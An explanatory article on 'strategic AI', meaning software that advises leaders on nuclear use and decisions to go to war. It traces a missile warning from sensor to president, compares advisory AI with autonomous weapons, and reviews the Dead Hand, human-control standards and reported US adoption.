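# Strategic AI: systems that advise on nuclear and strategic decisions

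## What is strategic AI, and where does it enter a nuclear decision?

Strategic AI is artificial intelligence that informs or recommends decisions about using nuclear weapons, escalating a conflict or going to war, while a human formally decides. A program that rates a radar track as a probable missile counts if its rating reaches the people who decide whether to retaliate. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, also counts when it drafts the intelligence summary a head of government reads in a crisis.

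Leaders make nuclear decisions on second-hand information. Satellites and radars detect a launch, officers and software interpret the signal, and staff turn the interpretation into a briefing and a set of possible responses. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), contrasts the American and Russian systems, which serve a single decision-maker, with those of India and Pakistan, where the prime minister leads a collective authority. In both kinds of system, leaders rely on information and options that other people have selected and described, and AI can do some of that selecting and describing.

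### The definition and its boundary

Each part of the definition excludes a kind of software. A system that can act without a person's approval is an automated launcher or an autonomous weapon, which raises different problems. Software that helps with immediate battlefield choices, such as which vehicle to strike, is a targeting aid. A lot of software used in nuclear forces is also excluded because it doesn't inform decisions about war.

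Battlefield and strategic decisions are the hardest to separate, because tactical tools can have very large effects. Payne (2018), in the *Survival* article *Artificial Intelligence*, imagined shoals of underwater robots that make it harder for submarines to hide, and so threaten the forces a state relies on to retaliate. Such robots would change a leader's calculations without advising the leader. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish three ways AI could affect nuclear use: it could be given discretion to decide, it could supply input to human deciders, or it could alter the nuclear balance. Strategic AI covers only the second.

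The field has no agreed name for these systems. Nuclear specialists tend to write about "AI in NC3", after the command system explained in the next part, but that phrase leaves out everything a leader reads from other sources. "Decision support" is too broad. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, applies it to strategic, operational and tactical work, so it covers targeting aids as well as systems that advise in the war room. Erskine and Miller prefer "resort-to-force decision making", meaning a state's decision to start or enter a war, and describe their subject as a move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". Their category also includes automated self-defence, in which a machine could start the fighting. They introduced it in 2024 in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, where they judged that AI had so far had only a limited and indirect influence on decisions to initiate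 war.

The distinction between tactical and strategic AI comes largely from Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London. His 2018 article distinguishes AI that fights from "strategic-level AI" that would serve senior decision-makers as an "oracle", and at one point calls this adviser "strategic AI". Payne expected the tactical uses to come first, because strategic decisions involve more ambiguous data and have no clear measure of success for a machine to optimize. The idea is slightly older, as the article cites a 2016 paper by Payne and Kareem Ayoub for the view that AI would be useful at both levels.

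His usage is looser than the definition above, though, and ranges from the oracle to machines that craft strategy themselves. According to the review from Air University Press, his book of the same year contrasts narrow, tactical AI with a future machine that has general intelligence. Hurst advertised *I, Warbot* (2021) as an account of AI both in battle and in an advisory role, in the headquarters where generals and politicians weigh up what to do. One reviewer doubted that the advisory role could work, arguing in War on the Rocks' *Warbots* that AI is good at tactics but lacks the creativity that strategy demands. That may be right, but a system counts as strategic AI if its output reaches the decision, even if it is a poor strategist.

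### Five functions of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and hardware a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Saltini and colleagues cite estimates that the American version has more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Early warning is the part a state uses to determine whether it is under missile attack. Decision support is software that gathers, filters, interprets or ranks information and options for whoever decides.

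In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, separates this machinery from nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. He lists five functions of NC2. The AI uses in the table illustrate where software could fit and are not a record of what any state has installed.

| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI | Strategic AI? |
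|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting which missile parts will fail and scheduling repairs | No |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | Generating and comparing strike options | Yes, if the options go to the people who decide |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, targets and world events | Combining satellite and radar data to judge whether a launch is real | Yes |
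| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Summarising the crisis and setting out options with their likely consequences | Yes |
| Force direction | Carrying out a decision, including an order to stop | Routing an order around damaged communication links | No, because the choice has already been made |

Maintenance scheduling is not strategic AI, but the same databases can feed a display of how many missiles are ready to fire. In a small way, that display advises a leader who reads it during a crisis. Saltini and colleagues include automated reporting of force readiness among the decision-support technologies in NC3.

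The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes a deliberate planning process that moves from setting objectives to selecting targets to matching weapons and forces to them. Staff therefore prepare much of what a president could choose in an emergency long before it begins. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to make these plans less fixed by continuously generating and reordering strike options as new intelligence arrives. In both cases, the software helps determine which options the president has, though the president may never interact with it.

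### One warning, from sensor to president

The nuclear decision with the least time to make is whether to launch under attack. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* defines this as firing US land-based missiles after enemy missiles have taken off but before they strike. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Russian intercontinental missiles would reach US targets in 30 minutes or less. It also reported an estimate from Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer and later a disarmament specialist at Princeton, that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide.

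The disarmament group Global Zero (2020) drew up a timeline of such an attack. One minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a missile whose engines will burn for four to seven minutes. The data go at once to several headquarters, including US Strategic Command, the Pentagon's command centre and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The satellites must distinguish the plume from the Earth behind it, and they are designed to identify the launch site, the trajectory and a potential target within seconds, according to Time's *What If Hawaii’s False Missile Alert Had Been Real?* This is the first point at which software can filter the data, by discarding heat that does not resemble a rocket before any officer sees it.

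Processing systems then score the data by comparing them with preset thresholds, such as a large thermal signature or a ballistic path, and automatically generate an alert when a signal crosses them. In the United States, Saltini and colleagues add, an alert also requires at least two different and independent sensor systems to detect the threat, so a satellite report needs support from ground radar or aircraft. Specialists call this independent confirmation, or dual phenomenology. It takes extra time because radars detect a missile later than satellites do. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the first US early-warning radars gave commanders 15 minutes' notice, and the option of launching on warning became more robust only when warning satellites arrived in the early 1970s. A machine-learning system could add its own score at this stage, such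 as the probability that an object is a warhead and not a decoy.

According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, officers at the command centres then combine the reports and check them against further sources, and NORAD informs the president. At this stage, software can summarise many tracks in one statement about who has launched what at whom. Doctrine partly determines how much doubt remains in that statement. The Nautilus Institute (2026) studied a redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning and noted that, at the regional theatre level, the doctrine accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert. An engineer who sets a classifier's alert threshold makes a similar trade-off, perhaps years before the alarm.

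The president now needs options. Saltini and colleagues report that command centres such as those at Strategic Command and NORAD have decision-assistance software that quickly shows leaders options and their consequences. Software of this kind could also rank the options or leave some out.

After the president decides, launching the missiles takes several more minutes. Crews needed less than five minutes for the Minuteman II launch sequence, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. A 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019) put the time between a presidential decision and Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Subtracting those seven minutes and Blair's ten from a 30-minute flight leaves 13 minutes to detect the attack, confirm it, find the president and give the briefing. This is a rough estimate, using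 figures from different decades. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

Shanahan points out that in some nuclear scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. They would then have no reason to rush, but software would have far more to do, because staff would have time to commission assessments, compare forecasts of an adversary's next move and redraft the options.

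### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers very different programs along this route. The oldest are sets of rules. An engineer writes down the condition for an alert, and the computer applies it to every signal. Such a program can be wrong, and badly wrong in a case nobody foresaw, but anyone with access can read the rule and see why the alarm went off. Many people would not call these programs AI, but they are relevant here because they shaped nuclear warnings well before machine learning, and because newer software would often replace them or be built on top of them.

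Developers train a machine-learning classifier by showing it many recordings labeled with the right answer, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts new recordings well. It usually outputs a category with a score. Saltini and colleagues think that pattern recognition could separate normal activity from threats much faster than existing methods, and that combining several sensors could reduce false positives. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train on test launches and simulations and hope that a real attack would look similar.

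A large language model given a stack of intelligence reports can write a summary, an estimate of what the adversary wants, or three courses of action with arguments for each. Governments are already exploring roles of this kind, from pattern recognition in intelligence analysis to scenario planning, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). A language model will respond to whatever question a staff officer types, whereas a classifier on a radar feed is limited to one question that its designers fixed in advance. The response looks much like the work of a human analyst. Erskine and Miller stress that such models predict which symbol is likely to come next rather than seek the truth, and that the same process produces both true and false statements. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that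 supports nuclear decisions. Later models may well be less brittle, but opacity is the harder problem because a president with ten minutes to decide cannot audit how a model arrived at its assessment.

Rules and classifiers suit the early part of the warning sequence, where the input is sensor data. Language models suit the later part and much work outside the sequence.

### Advice from outside the nuclear system

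Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a language model to summarize 200 reports on a rival's troop movements. The model leaves out the reports that suggest the movements are an exercise. A colleague uses the summary in a longer assessment, and two sentences of that assessment enter the leader's morning briefing. A week later a missile warning arrives, and the leader interprets it believing that the rival is preparing for war. The model's omissions helped shape a nuclear decision, even though no AI was used in NC3.

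Shanahan considers routes like this one arguably a more immediate and underestimated risk. His examples include the computer vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and language models that staff use to frame problems and analyse missions. The people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI has influenced their understanding of events, because a broader assessment can include a model's output without attributing it. Most American NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, as Saltini and colleagues note, so a tool installed for ordinary military work may already be inside the nuclear system.

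An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicts that the line between machines that analyse data and humans who exercise judgement will blur into a continuum across the whole chain of command. That would make it hard to contain the strategic effects of AI that supports only tactical decisions. The definition of strategic AI still holds, because it depends on which decision the output reaches, not on where the software is located. But applying the definition means tracing an output through several offices, which may not keep track of it.

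The advice is also unlikely to have a single source to trace. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller think each will probably build or buy its own AI systems. A president could then receive competing machine-generated assessments of the same crisis, or a single consolidated recommendation that hides the differences between them.

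## How does an AI that advises differ from a weapon that acts on its own?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it mistakes a bus for a tank, it fires at the bus. When an advisory system makes the same mistake, it produces a false sentence or a wrong number, which harms nobody until a person acts on it. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the main risk of decision support "epistemic distortion", meaning that a machine's inferences change what people believe about their situation.

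Several other differences follow from this one.

| | Autonomous weapon | Strategic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Path from error to harm | The weapon attacks the wrong target | A person acts on a false belief or chooses from a poor set of options |
| Where people have control | Mostly before activation, when they set the area, the targets and the running time | Whenever someone reads the output, up to the moment of the order |
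| Use and testing | Trials and repeated engagements, with hits and misses that engineers can count | Rare decisions, with no view of what would have happened otherwise |
| What outsiders can see | Often the damage, and sometimes the weapon | Usually nothing, unless an official reveals it |
| Who answers for an error | The commander who deployed it and the state, perhaps also the maker | Formally the leader, though many others shaped the choice |
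| Main body of law | Rules on conduct in war | Rules on going to war |

The most important difference may be that a weapon is easier to test. A navy can fire an interceptor at target drones and count the misses. Advice on whether to enter a war can be checked against far fewer cases. As Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out in *Integrators at war*, a state makes one decision to enter a war and then a great many decisions to use force within it. Each decision to go to war also tends to involve a new enemy, so records of earlier ones may mislead. Hindsight doesn't help much either. If a leader orders a pre-emptive strike because software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have come.

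Only the recommendation to fight is untestable. An analyst can compare a summary with the reports behind it, and radar can confirm or contradict a satellite warning within minutes.

Outsiders also have less evidence of an AI adviser than of an autonomous weapon, because an adviser's output can stay inside one building. A strike leaves debris and witnesses, although the debris may not show whether a person or a machine chose the target. Müller and colleagues suggest that a government might need spies, or inferences from a rival's behaviour, to learn whether the rival uses language models in decisions about war.

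An AI that advises and a weapon that acts on its own raise different legal questions. A weapon's attacks raise questions under the rules on conduct in war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Advice on whether to use force raises questions under the rules on going to war, which determine whether a state may fight at all. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence, but Amoroso and colleagues discuss the problem of "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake can justify the response, and have mostly discussed the question for cyberattacks. A false missile warning from an AI system would pose the same problem with far worse consequences.

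Nuclear advice involves both the law of armed conflict and the law on self-defence. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the rules of armed conflict, but it did not rule out their use in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before using it, but it is less clear whether this covers an AI adviser. Müller and colleagues think the article arguably includes AI for decisions about going to war. They concede that a reviewer could not reach a firm conclusion, because nobody can fully predict how such a system will behave. The wording also does not easily cover a program that summarises intelligence for a prime minister.

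### One crisis with a weapon, then with an adviser

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, Norland and Estria, dispute a strait. One night a cargo plane with a broken transponder flies low from Estria's coast towards a Norland frigate, and the frigate's radar software classifies the plane as a cruise missile.

In one version of the story, the captain has switched on an autonomous interceptor, which destroys the plane within seconds. Engineers could have caught the error months earlier by flying an aircraft without a transponder past the radar. The captain could have prevented the shootdown by restricting the interceptor to faster objects, or by leaving it off while civilian flights were using the strait. An operator with an abort button might have had a few seconds to stop it. After that, nobody can save the crew, but the two governments can still prevent a war. They have wreckage and a radar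 recording, and Norland can apologise.

Now suppose the frigate has no interceptor and the same wrong classification goes to software that ranks options for Norland's president. The software also has reports that Estrian missile units are moving, though they are on an annual exercise. It ranks a strike on Estria's coastal batteries above a naval alert and puts a phone call to Estria's president last.

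More people can stop this error. A radar officer could notice that the object is too slow. An analyst could check whether the missile units moved on the same date last year. A minister could ask why Estria would begin a war with one missile, and Norland's president could make the call anyway. But each needs a reason to doubt a ranking in which two pieces of evidence seem to confirm each other. Time pressure and the habit of trusting machine output make doubt less likely.

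If the president orders the strike, Estria will probably fire back, and its response will look like proof that it had planned to attack. Investigators could later establish that the object was a cargo plane, but not whether the two states would have gone to war that month anyway. More people have a chance to catch the adviser's error before it causes harm, but an ordinary test flight might have exposed the interceptor's error in time to fix it before deployment.

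### Target lists and automatic defences

Some systems have features of both. Target-recommendation software advises on whom or what to attack in a war already under way. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, and that the people with the highest scores become candidates for attack. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike.

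Amoroso and colleagues draw on investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose anonymous military sources described how little review that approval could involve. One said that automation had raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another reported spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The investigations reported an error rate of roughly 10 percent. These figures come from unnamed insiders, and Israel has played down the software as a glorified spreadsheet. If the figures are roughly right, a human was in the loop but had little control.

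Lavender is not strategic AI, because its list goes to officers choosing battlefield targets, and the law on conduct in war applies to each strike. A similar list would be strategic if it went to a cabinet deciding whether to kill another state's leader or destroy its early-warning radars.

Automated self-defence acts as a weapon, but its errors can have strategic effects. Messmer (2025) recalls in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the American Patriot missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though human operators were in the loop. That happened between allies during a war. The same error against a rival's aircraft in peacetime could start a war that no leader had chosen. Automated self-defence falls outside strategic AI because it fires by itself and doesn't advise anyone, but the rules on going to war still apply to the result.

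### Perimeter

Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is the hardest system to classify as an adviser or a weapon. The Soviet Union built it to retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders, and the outline of how it works is fairly well established. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that leaders who suspected an attack could issue a "preliminary command". This connected the channels through which a launch order could travel and authorised at least one reserve command post to give that order. The post first had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Special command missiles could then transmit the order directly to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate headquarters.

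Blair (1993) made the first details public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He described a test on 13 November 1984 in which a command missile launched from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet system needed human approval. Blair, who had interviewed Russians involved in designing and operating it, wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". According to *the dead hand* (2009), a post on P. D. Smith's website, some former Soviet officials interviewed later questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system, but the interviews also raised the possibility that it needed no human approval at all.

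Podvig relies on Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would switch on in a period of threat and announce to the adversary as a deterrent. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the documents indicate that the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though he considers it unknown how much freedom the reserve crew had. His account is the most convincing because it uses records from the time as well as memories. The 1984 test doesn't contradict it, because the test showed that an order could travel automatically from one missile to another, not that a machine could decide to send it.

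Perimeter's present condition is less certain. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises a Wired story based on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. According to that story, Perimeter entered service in 1985 and was still being improved decades later. Podvig cautions that today's Russian procedures may differ from the Soviet ones. None of these accounts describes machine learning, and the launch conditions resemble the hand-written rules of early warning software.

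The United States also feared losing its leaders. According to Blair (2014), successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, but Soviet leaders would not delegate that power to officers and automated retaliation instead.

Perimeter therefore resembles strategic AI only if its crew can refuse to launch. In that case, the sensors that report explosions and silence from Moscow inform a human decision about nuclear use, and AI that interpreted those signals would be strategic AI. In a fully automatic mode, Perimeter would be a launcher that acts on its own. Advice could also matter earlier, when leaders decide whether to give the preliminary command. Podvig notes that the threshold for this command is not prohibitively high, because the command does not launch anything. Software that exaggerated a warning could lead leaders to activate the reserve post sooner.

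### Extending human control to advice

Meaningful human control began as a demand about autonomous weapons. It requires that a person have enough understanding, time and power to make a real choice. Amoroso and colleagues argue that it should also apply to systems that only advise. In their view, the role of humans in the use of weapons is to catch the machine's failures, answer for the outcome and exercise moral judgment. A person always makes the decision when an AI only advises, but they argue that someone who lacks the time or information to find a mistake is no safeguard against it, even if that person signs every order.

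Their standard for advisers adapts one that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. For a weapon, people must be able to assess whether it will attack only legitimate military targets, and to intervene, which presupposes limits on how long, where and on what scale it operates. For an adviser, people must be able to do the following:

- judge whether the machine's perceptions are true
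- form a considered view of its recommendations
- estimate the real effects of acting on them
- filter out bad information and advice

To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues want interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes points, a clear division of responsibility from design to use, and training that teaches scepticism as well as how to operate the system.

Amoroso and colleagues make a good case that approval alone is not control, but their standard is harder to meet than the autonomous weapons standard it copies. A commander can shrink an autonomous weapon's operating area until its behaviour becomes fairly predictable. A president who receives a missile warning cannot narrow the problem in this way, and an interface that slows the decision uses up minutes the president doesn't have. Read strictly, the standard would exclude opaque AI from any decision to launch under attack,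 though a short briefing would be enough to satisfy a loose reading. Amoroso and colleagues lean towards the strict reading, since they argue that the time needed to verify an AI warning could cancel out the time the AI saves.

### Advice and just war

Control over advice is only useful if the advice addresses the right question. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines this using two principles from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how states may fight. Under these principles, a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should not use limited force, such as a single air strike, if that is likely to escalate into full war.

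Both principles require estimating probabilities, so they seem well suited to machine prediction. Humans have often made these estimates poorly. Leaders regularly overrate their chances, and in February 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Renic grants that software could process more data than human staff and would not act out of revenge or panic.

Renic objects that nobody can calculate the probability of success without first deciding what success is. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Wars fought for other aims are a weak guide to any of these, and willpower and luck are hard to measure. He adds that in Libya in 2011, a good forecasting system would have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory, but the political collapse that followed lay outside the military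 question. He worries that a precise answer to the military question will discourage leaders from asking the wider one.

That worry is reasonable, but his historical cases don't show that AI would make things worse. No machine learning was involved when American officials in Vietnam relied on enemy body counts or when NATO governments neglected Libya's future. A language model can also list ways a victory might go wrong, if someone asks. His argument works better against software that gives a leader a single percentage or ranking than against software that sets out objections. It does show that accuracy is not enough, because a correct forecast of victory doesn't settle whether the war would be just.

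### The people who fit AI into the decision

Müller and colleagues use the term "integrators" for the people who decide, for example, whether the software shows a ranking or a list of objections. These project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in human behaviour fit a model into existing procedures, working between the developers who build it and the leaders and advisers who use it. In the Norland crisis, an integrator could have required the display to keep the radar track separate from the troop reports, so the president could see how weak each was.

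As an example of what happens without integrators, Müller and colleagues cite the senior American officials who discussed a coming attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number under a contact's name, and there was no procedure for checking it.

They also consider a hypothetical government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions about war. The integrator should first ask whether any such model is fit for this purpose, and may advise against using one. If the government goes ahead, the integrator's tasks include recording the model's inputs and outputs, checking the outputs against legal and military doctrine with separate software, and preparing a way to shut the model down. Several people should independently verify the case for an attack before anyone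 acts on the model's advice. But if these safeguards become too cumbersome, a powerful user may bypass them and secretly consult the model's public version.

It seems fair for integrators to share responsibility for an error if they chose unsuitable data or hid the model's uncertainty. How large their share should be is less clear, because the ministers and generals who use their systems can overrule them or end their contracts. An integrator who reported a danger in writing and lost the argument should not take the blame for it. The leader who gave the order remains responsible in any case, but there is an incentive to defer to the system. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine. The integrator framework comes from work on ethics in mathematics and has been used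 in industry and teaching. Its application to war is a reasoned proposal that has not been tested in a real or simulated war room.

### Is the distinction artificial?

The same model can be part of an advisory system or an autonomous weapon. A vision model that recognises missile launchers can mark them on an analyst's screen or steer a drone into them. A language model that ranks options could also send the orders if someone connected it to the right network. Some weapons switch from human guidance to autonomy in flight. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian modules that let a human-guided drone complete its attack on its own when jamming cuts the link to its operator.

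The difference between an AI that advises and a weapon that acts on its own is how people use the model. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it is strategic AI, and a state could turn an adviser into an automatic launcher by removing the approval step. The law similarly treats advising a client about a contract differently from signing it on the client's behalf, even when the same lawyer does both.

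In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers should discuss specific systems and uses, because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Clearview AI's facial recognition may have ethnic biases, whereas Primer's software for intercepted speech might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching its own policies, raises few concerns despite using a language model, because it mostly finds documents and writes little. By this reasoning, "strategic AI" is too broad a term, since it covers both a missile classifier and a chatbot that drafts briefings.

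Each system needs its own engineering tests, because a classifier's false alarm rate doesn't show how often a language model omits an important report. Other problems come from the decision itself. Decisions to go to war are rare and mostly secret, and the law of self-defence applies to them whichever program informed the leader. Wood and colleagues sort military systems largely by use. They treat target recommendation as more dangerous than intelligence processing because more depends on the output, though they acknowledge that both could make the same mistakes. They also hold that context usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible. Strategic AI is defined by one such context, but whether a particular system is acceptable there still depends on details such as its error rate, its interface and how many minutes the leader has.

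## What are nuclear-armed states using and building?

Public claims about AI in nuclear command can be sorted into three grades by the strength of their evidence. A claim counts as confirmed use if officials, or people close to the system, describe software that is already running. It counts as a stated plan if an official says what AI will or should do. Everything else is inference, where an analyst or journalist finds a contract, a technical paper or a press report and concludes that a state probably has some capability. The grades don't measure danger, so an inferred tool that predicts enemy launches may be more dangerous than a confirmed one that schedules repairs.

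Secrecy limits the public evidence on these systems. Pranay Vaddi, who used to direct arms control policy on the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how countries are integrating AI into their militaries is "obviously a well-kept secret". A state's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has no such systems. The United States features most in the public record partly because it publishes more about its nuclear forces than its rivals do.

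### What is already running in the United States

The best evidence that the United States uses AI in nuclear command, control and communications comes from a February 2025 workshop attended by thirty people from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks and the national security community. The organisers' summary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), records a broad understanding that AI is already part of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

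Much of this "AI" may be old software. According to the summary, the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, for jobs such as fusing data from several command centres for tactical warning. It is probably exploring machine learning, but the summary says it is unclear whether generative AI, which includes language models, is under consideration. A background paper for the same workshop says that "AI" in NC3 generally refers to systems that learn from data rather than follow rules written by people. By that definition, the rule-based fusion software would not be AI. The background paper also mentions "narrow AI tools" that the military has used for years on signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3, but does not specify how they work.

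The use of automation in early warning is confirmed. Machine learning is likely used there too, but this is less certain, and whether a language model is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is an open question. Even the confirmation relies on what people said at an unclassified meeting, and the meeting's summary does not name any warning system that uses AI. The summary also describes early 2025, and the technology has changed a lot since then.

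An older study, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), also concluded that nuclear-weapon states had already built AI into NC3, but that those systems had little in common with today's leading models. It examined the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Some of the automation dates from the Cold War, when both superpowers used computers to process radar warnings and plan the logistics of launch orders.

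### Time to check an answer

Presenters at the workshop were less concerned about AI outputs that people have time to validate than about outputs meant for decisions too rapid to allow validation. If software predicts that a pump will fail, an engineer can open the pump and check, but an officer who sees a missile warning has a few minutes and can only compare the warning with another sensor.

By this test, early warning should be among the more worrying uses. The Federation of American Scientists lists it with the low-stakes ones, close to maintenance, perhaps because the software merges data and leaves the interpretation to officers. That rating seems too low, because officers call the president on the basis of the merged data, and a fault in it would use up some of the few minutes available. The rating also applies to the present rule-based software, and a learned classifier doing the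 same job would need a new assessment.

Participants put planning, targeting and decision support in the higher-risk group. Planning is higher-risk even though staff write war plans long before a crisis and have months to check them, because they have no real nuclear war to compare an AI-generated strike option with. Participants therefore favoured AI where there are clear measures of success, real data and a person overseeing it.

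Old equipment also slows adoption. According to the workshop summary, much of American NC3 is not modern enough to support AI in operations right away. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) explains that many components were built with analog technology and are only now being converted to digital. That conversion removes an obstacle to AI but also exposes the system to new kinds of cyberattack.

### What American commanders say they want

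Senior officers' statements mostly describe plans. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the military was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex and urgent situations. This does not confirm that the tools were in use.

A month later Cotton gave an example. If the president told Cotton what he wanted done, Cotton might have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how to do it. He would much rather ask for a couple of minutes and come back with options. He also wanted to get intelligence products and the status of his own forces faster. He denied that his headquarters had, or would ever have, anything like the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

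Cotton's example is strategic AI by any definition, because the software would help produce the options a president chooses from. It also shows how an output can move from one of the workshop's two categories to the other. Staff who spend two hours preparing a set of options find some of the mistakes as they work. If software produces the options in two minutes, staff could spend the time saved checking them, but only if the president is willing to wait.

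Cotton told the Senate in March 2025, in testimony quoted by Hays, that Strategic Command "will use" AI to enable and accelerate human decisions. He asked for data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Hays takes the testimony as a sign of growing momentum, though Cotton was also acknowledging that the gap remained.

Air Force and Space Force officers were more specific at a symposium that TWZ attended in 2025. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the crew that will carry it out. He thought a human operator couldn't choose well with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment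 failures and spot trends in what adversaries are doing. Her trend analysis would count as strategic AI if it reached decision-makers, as she suggested it could, but Neuman's routing system would not, because it would act after the decision. All of these officers added that a human would stay in the loop.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, goes further in the ChinaTalk conversation, saying AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", except in the decision to use the weapons. In the same conversation, Vaddi imagines software that shows a president during a nuclear war which targets no longer matter for his objective, or which other weapons have already destroyed. Both men describe what AI could or should do, and neither confirms that such software exists.

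The analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear integration is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3.

### Conventional tools and the Iran campaign

These conventional uses have advanced much further. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. This counts as confirmed use, though that description could cover anything from translating intercepts to recommending whom to attack.

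The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes a much stronger claim about the same campaign, crediting AI with making its results possible. The American and Israeli bombing killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior security officials, and severely damaged missile production. The claim about AI is an inference, because the success of the strikes does not show how much the software contributed. The software was strategic AI if its analysis helped persuade leaders to start the campaign, but a targeting or planning aid if it only helped officers plan strikes that leaders had already chosen to make.

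The same institutions are also adopting commercial language models. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists two announcements. In December 2024 the Pentagon launched pilot projects to spread generative AI across 15 areas of work, including command and control and decision support. A month later OpenAI said that it would make its models available to up to 15,000 researchers at the national laboratories, partly for work on nuclear weapons security, and that one model would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Neither announcement shows that a language model advises anyone on using nuclear weapons. A laboratory scientist might, for example, ask a model about ageing materials in order to maintain the arsenal.

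Tools like these could still influence a nuclear decision without being installed in NC3. Suppose an intelligence unit adopts a language model during a conventional war to summarise reports on enemy missile brigades, some of which also have nuclear warheads. If the war escalates, the same software would then be summarising reports on nuclear forces for people considering nuclear use. Shanahan had this kind of concern about Project Maven. The workshop participants saw a similar risk that, because conventional and nuclear forces share so many systems, analyses made for one purpose may be used for another as people get used to relying on them.

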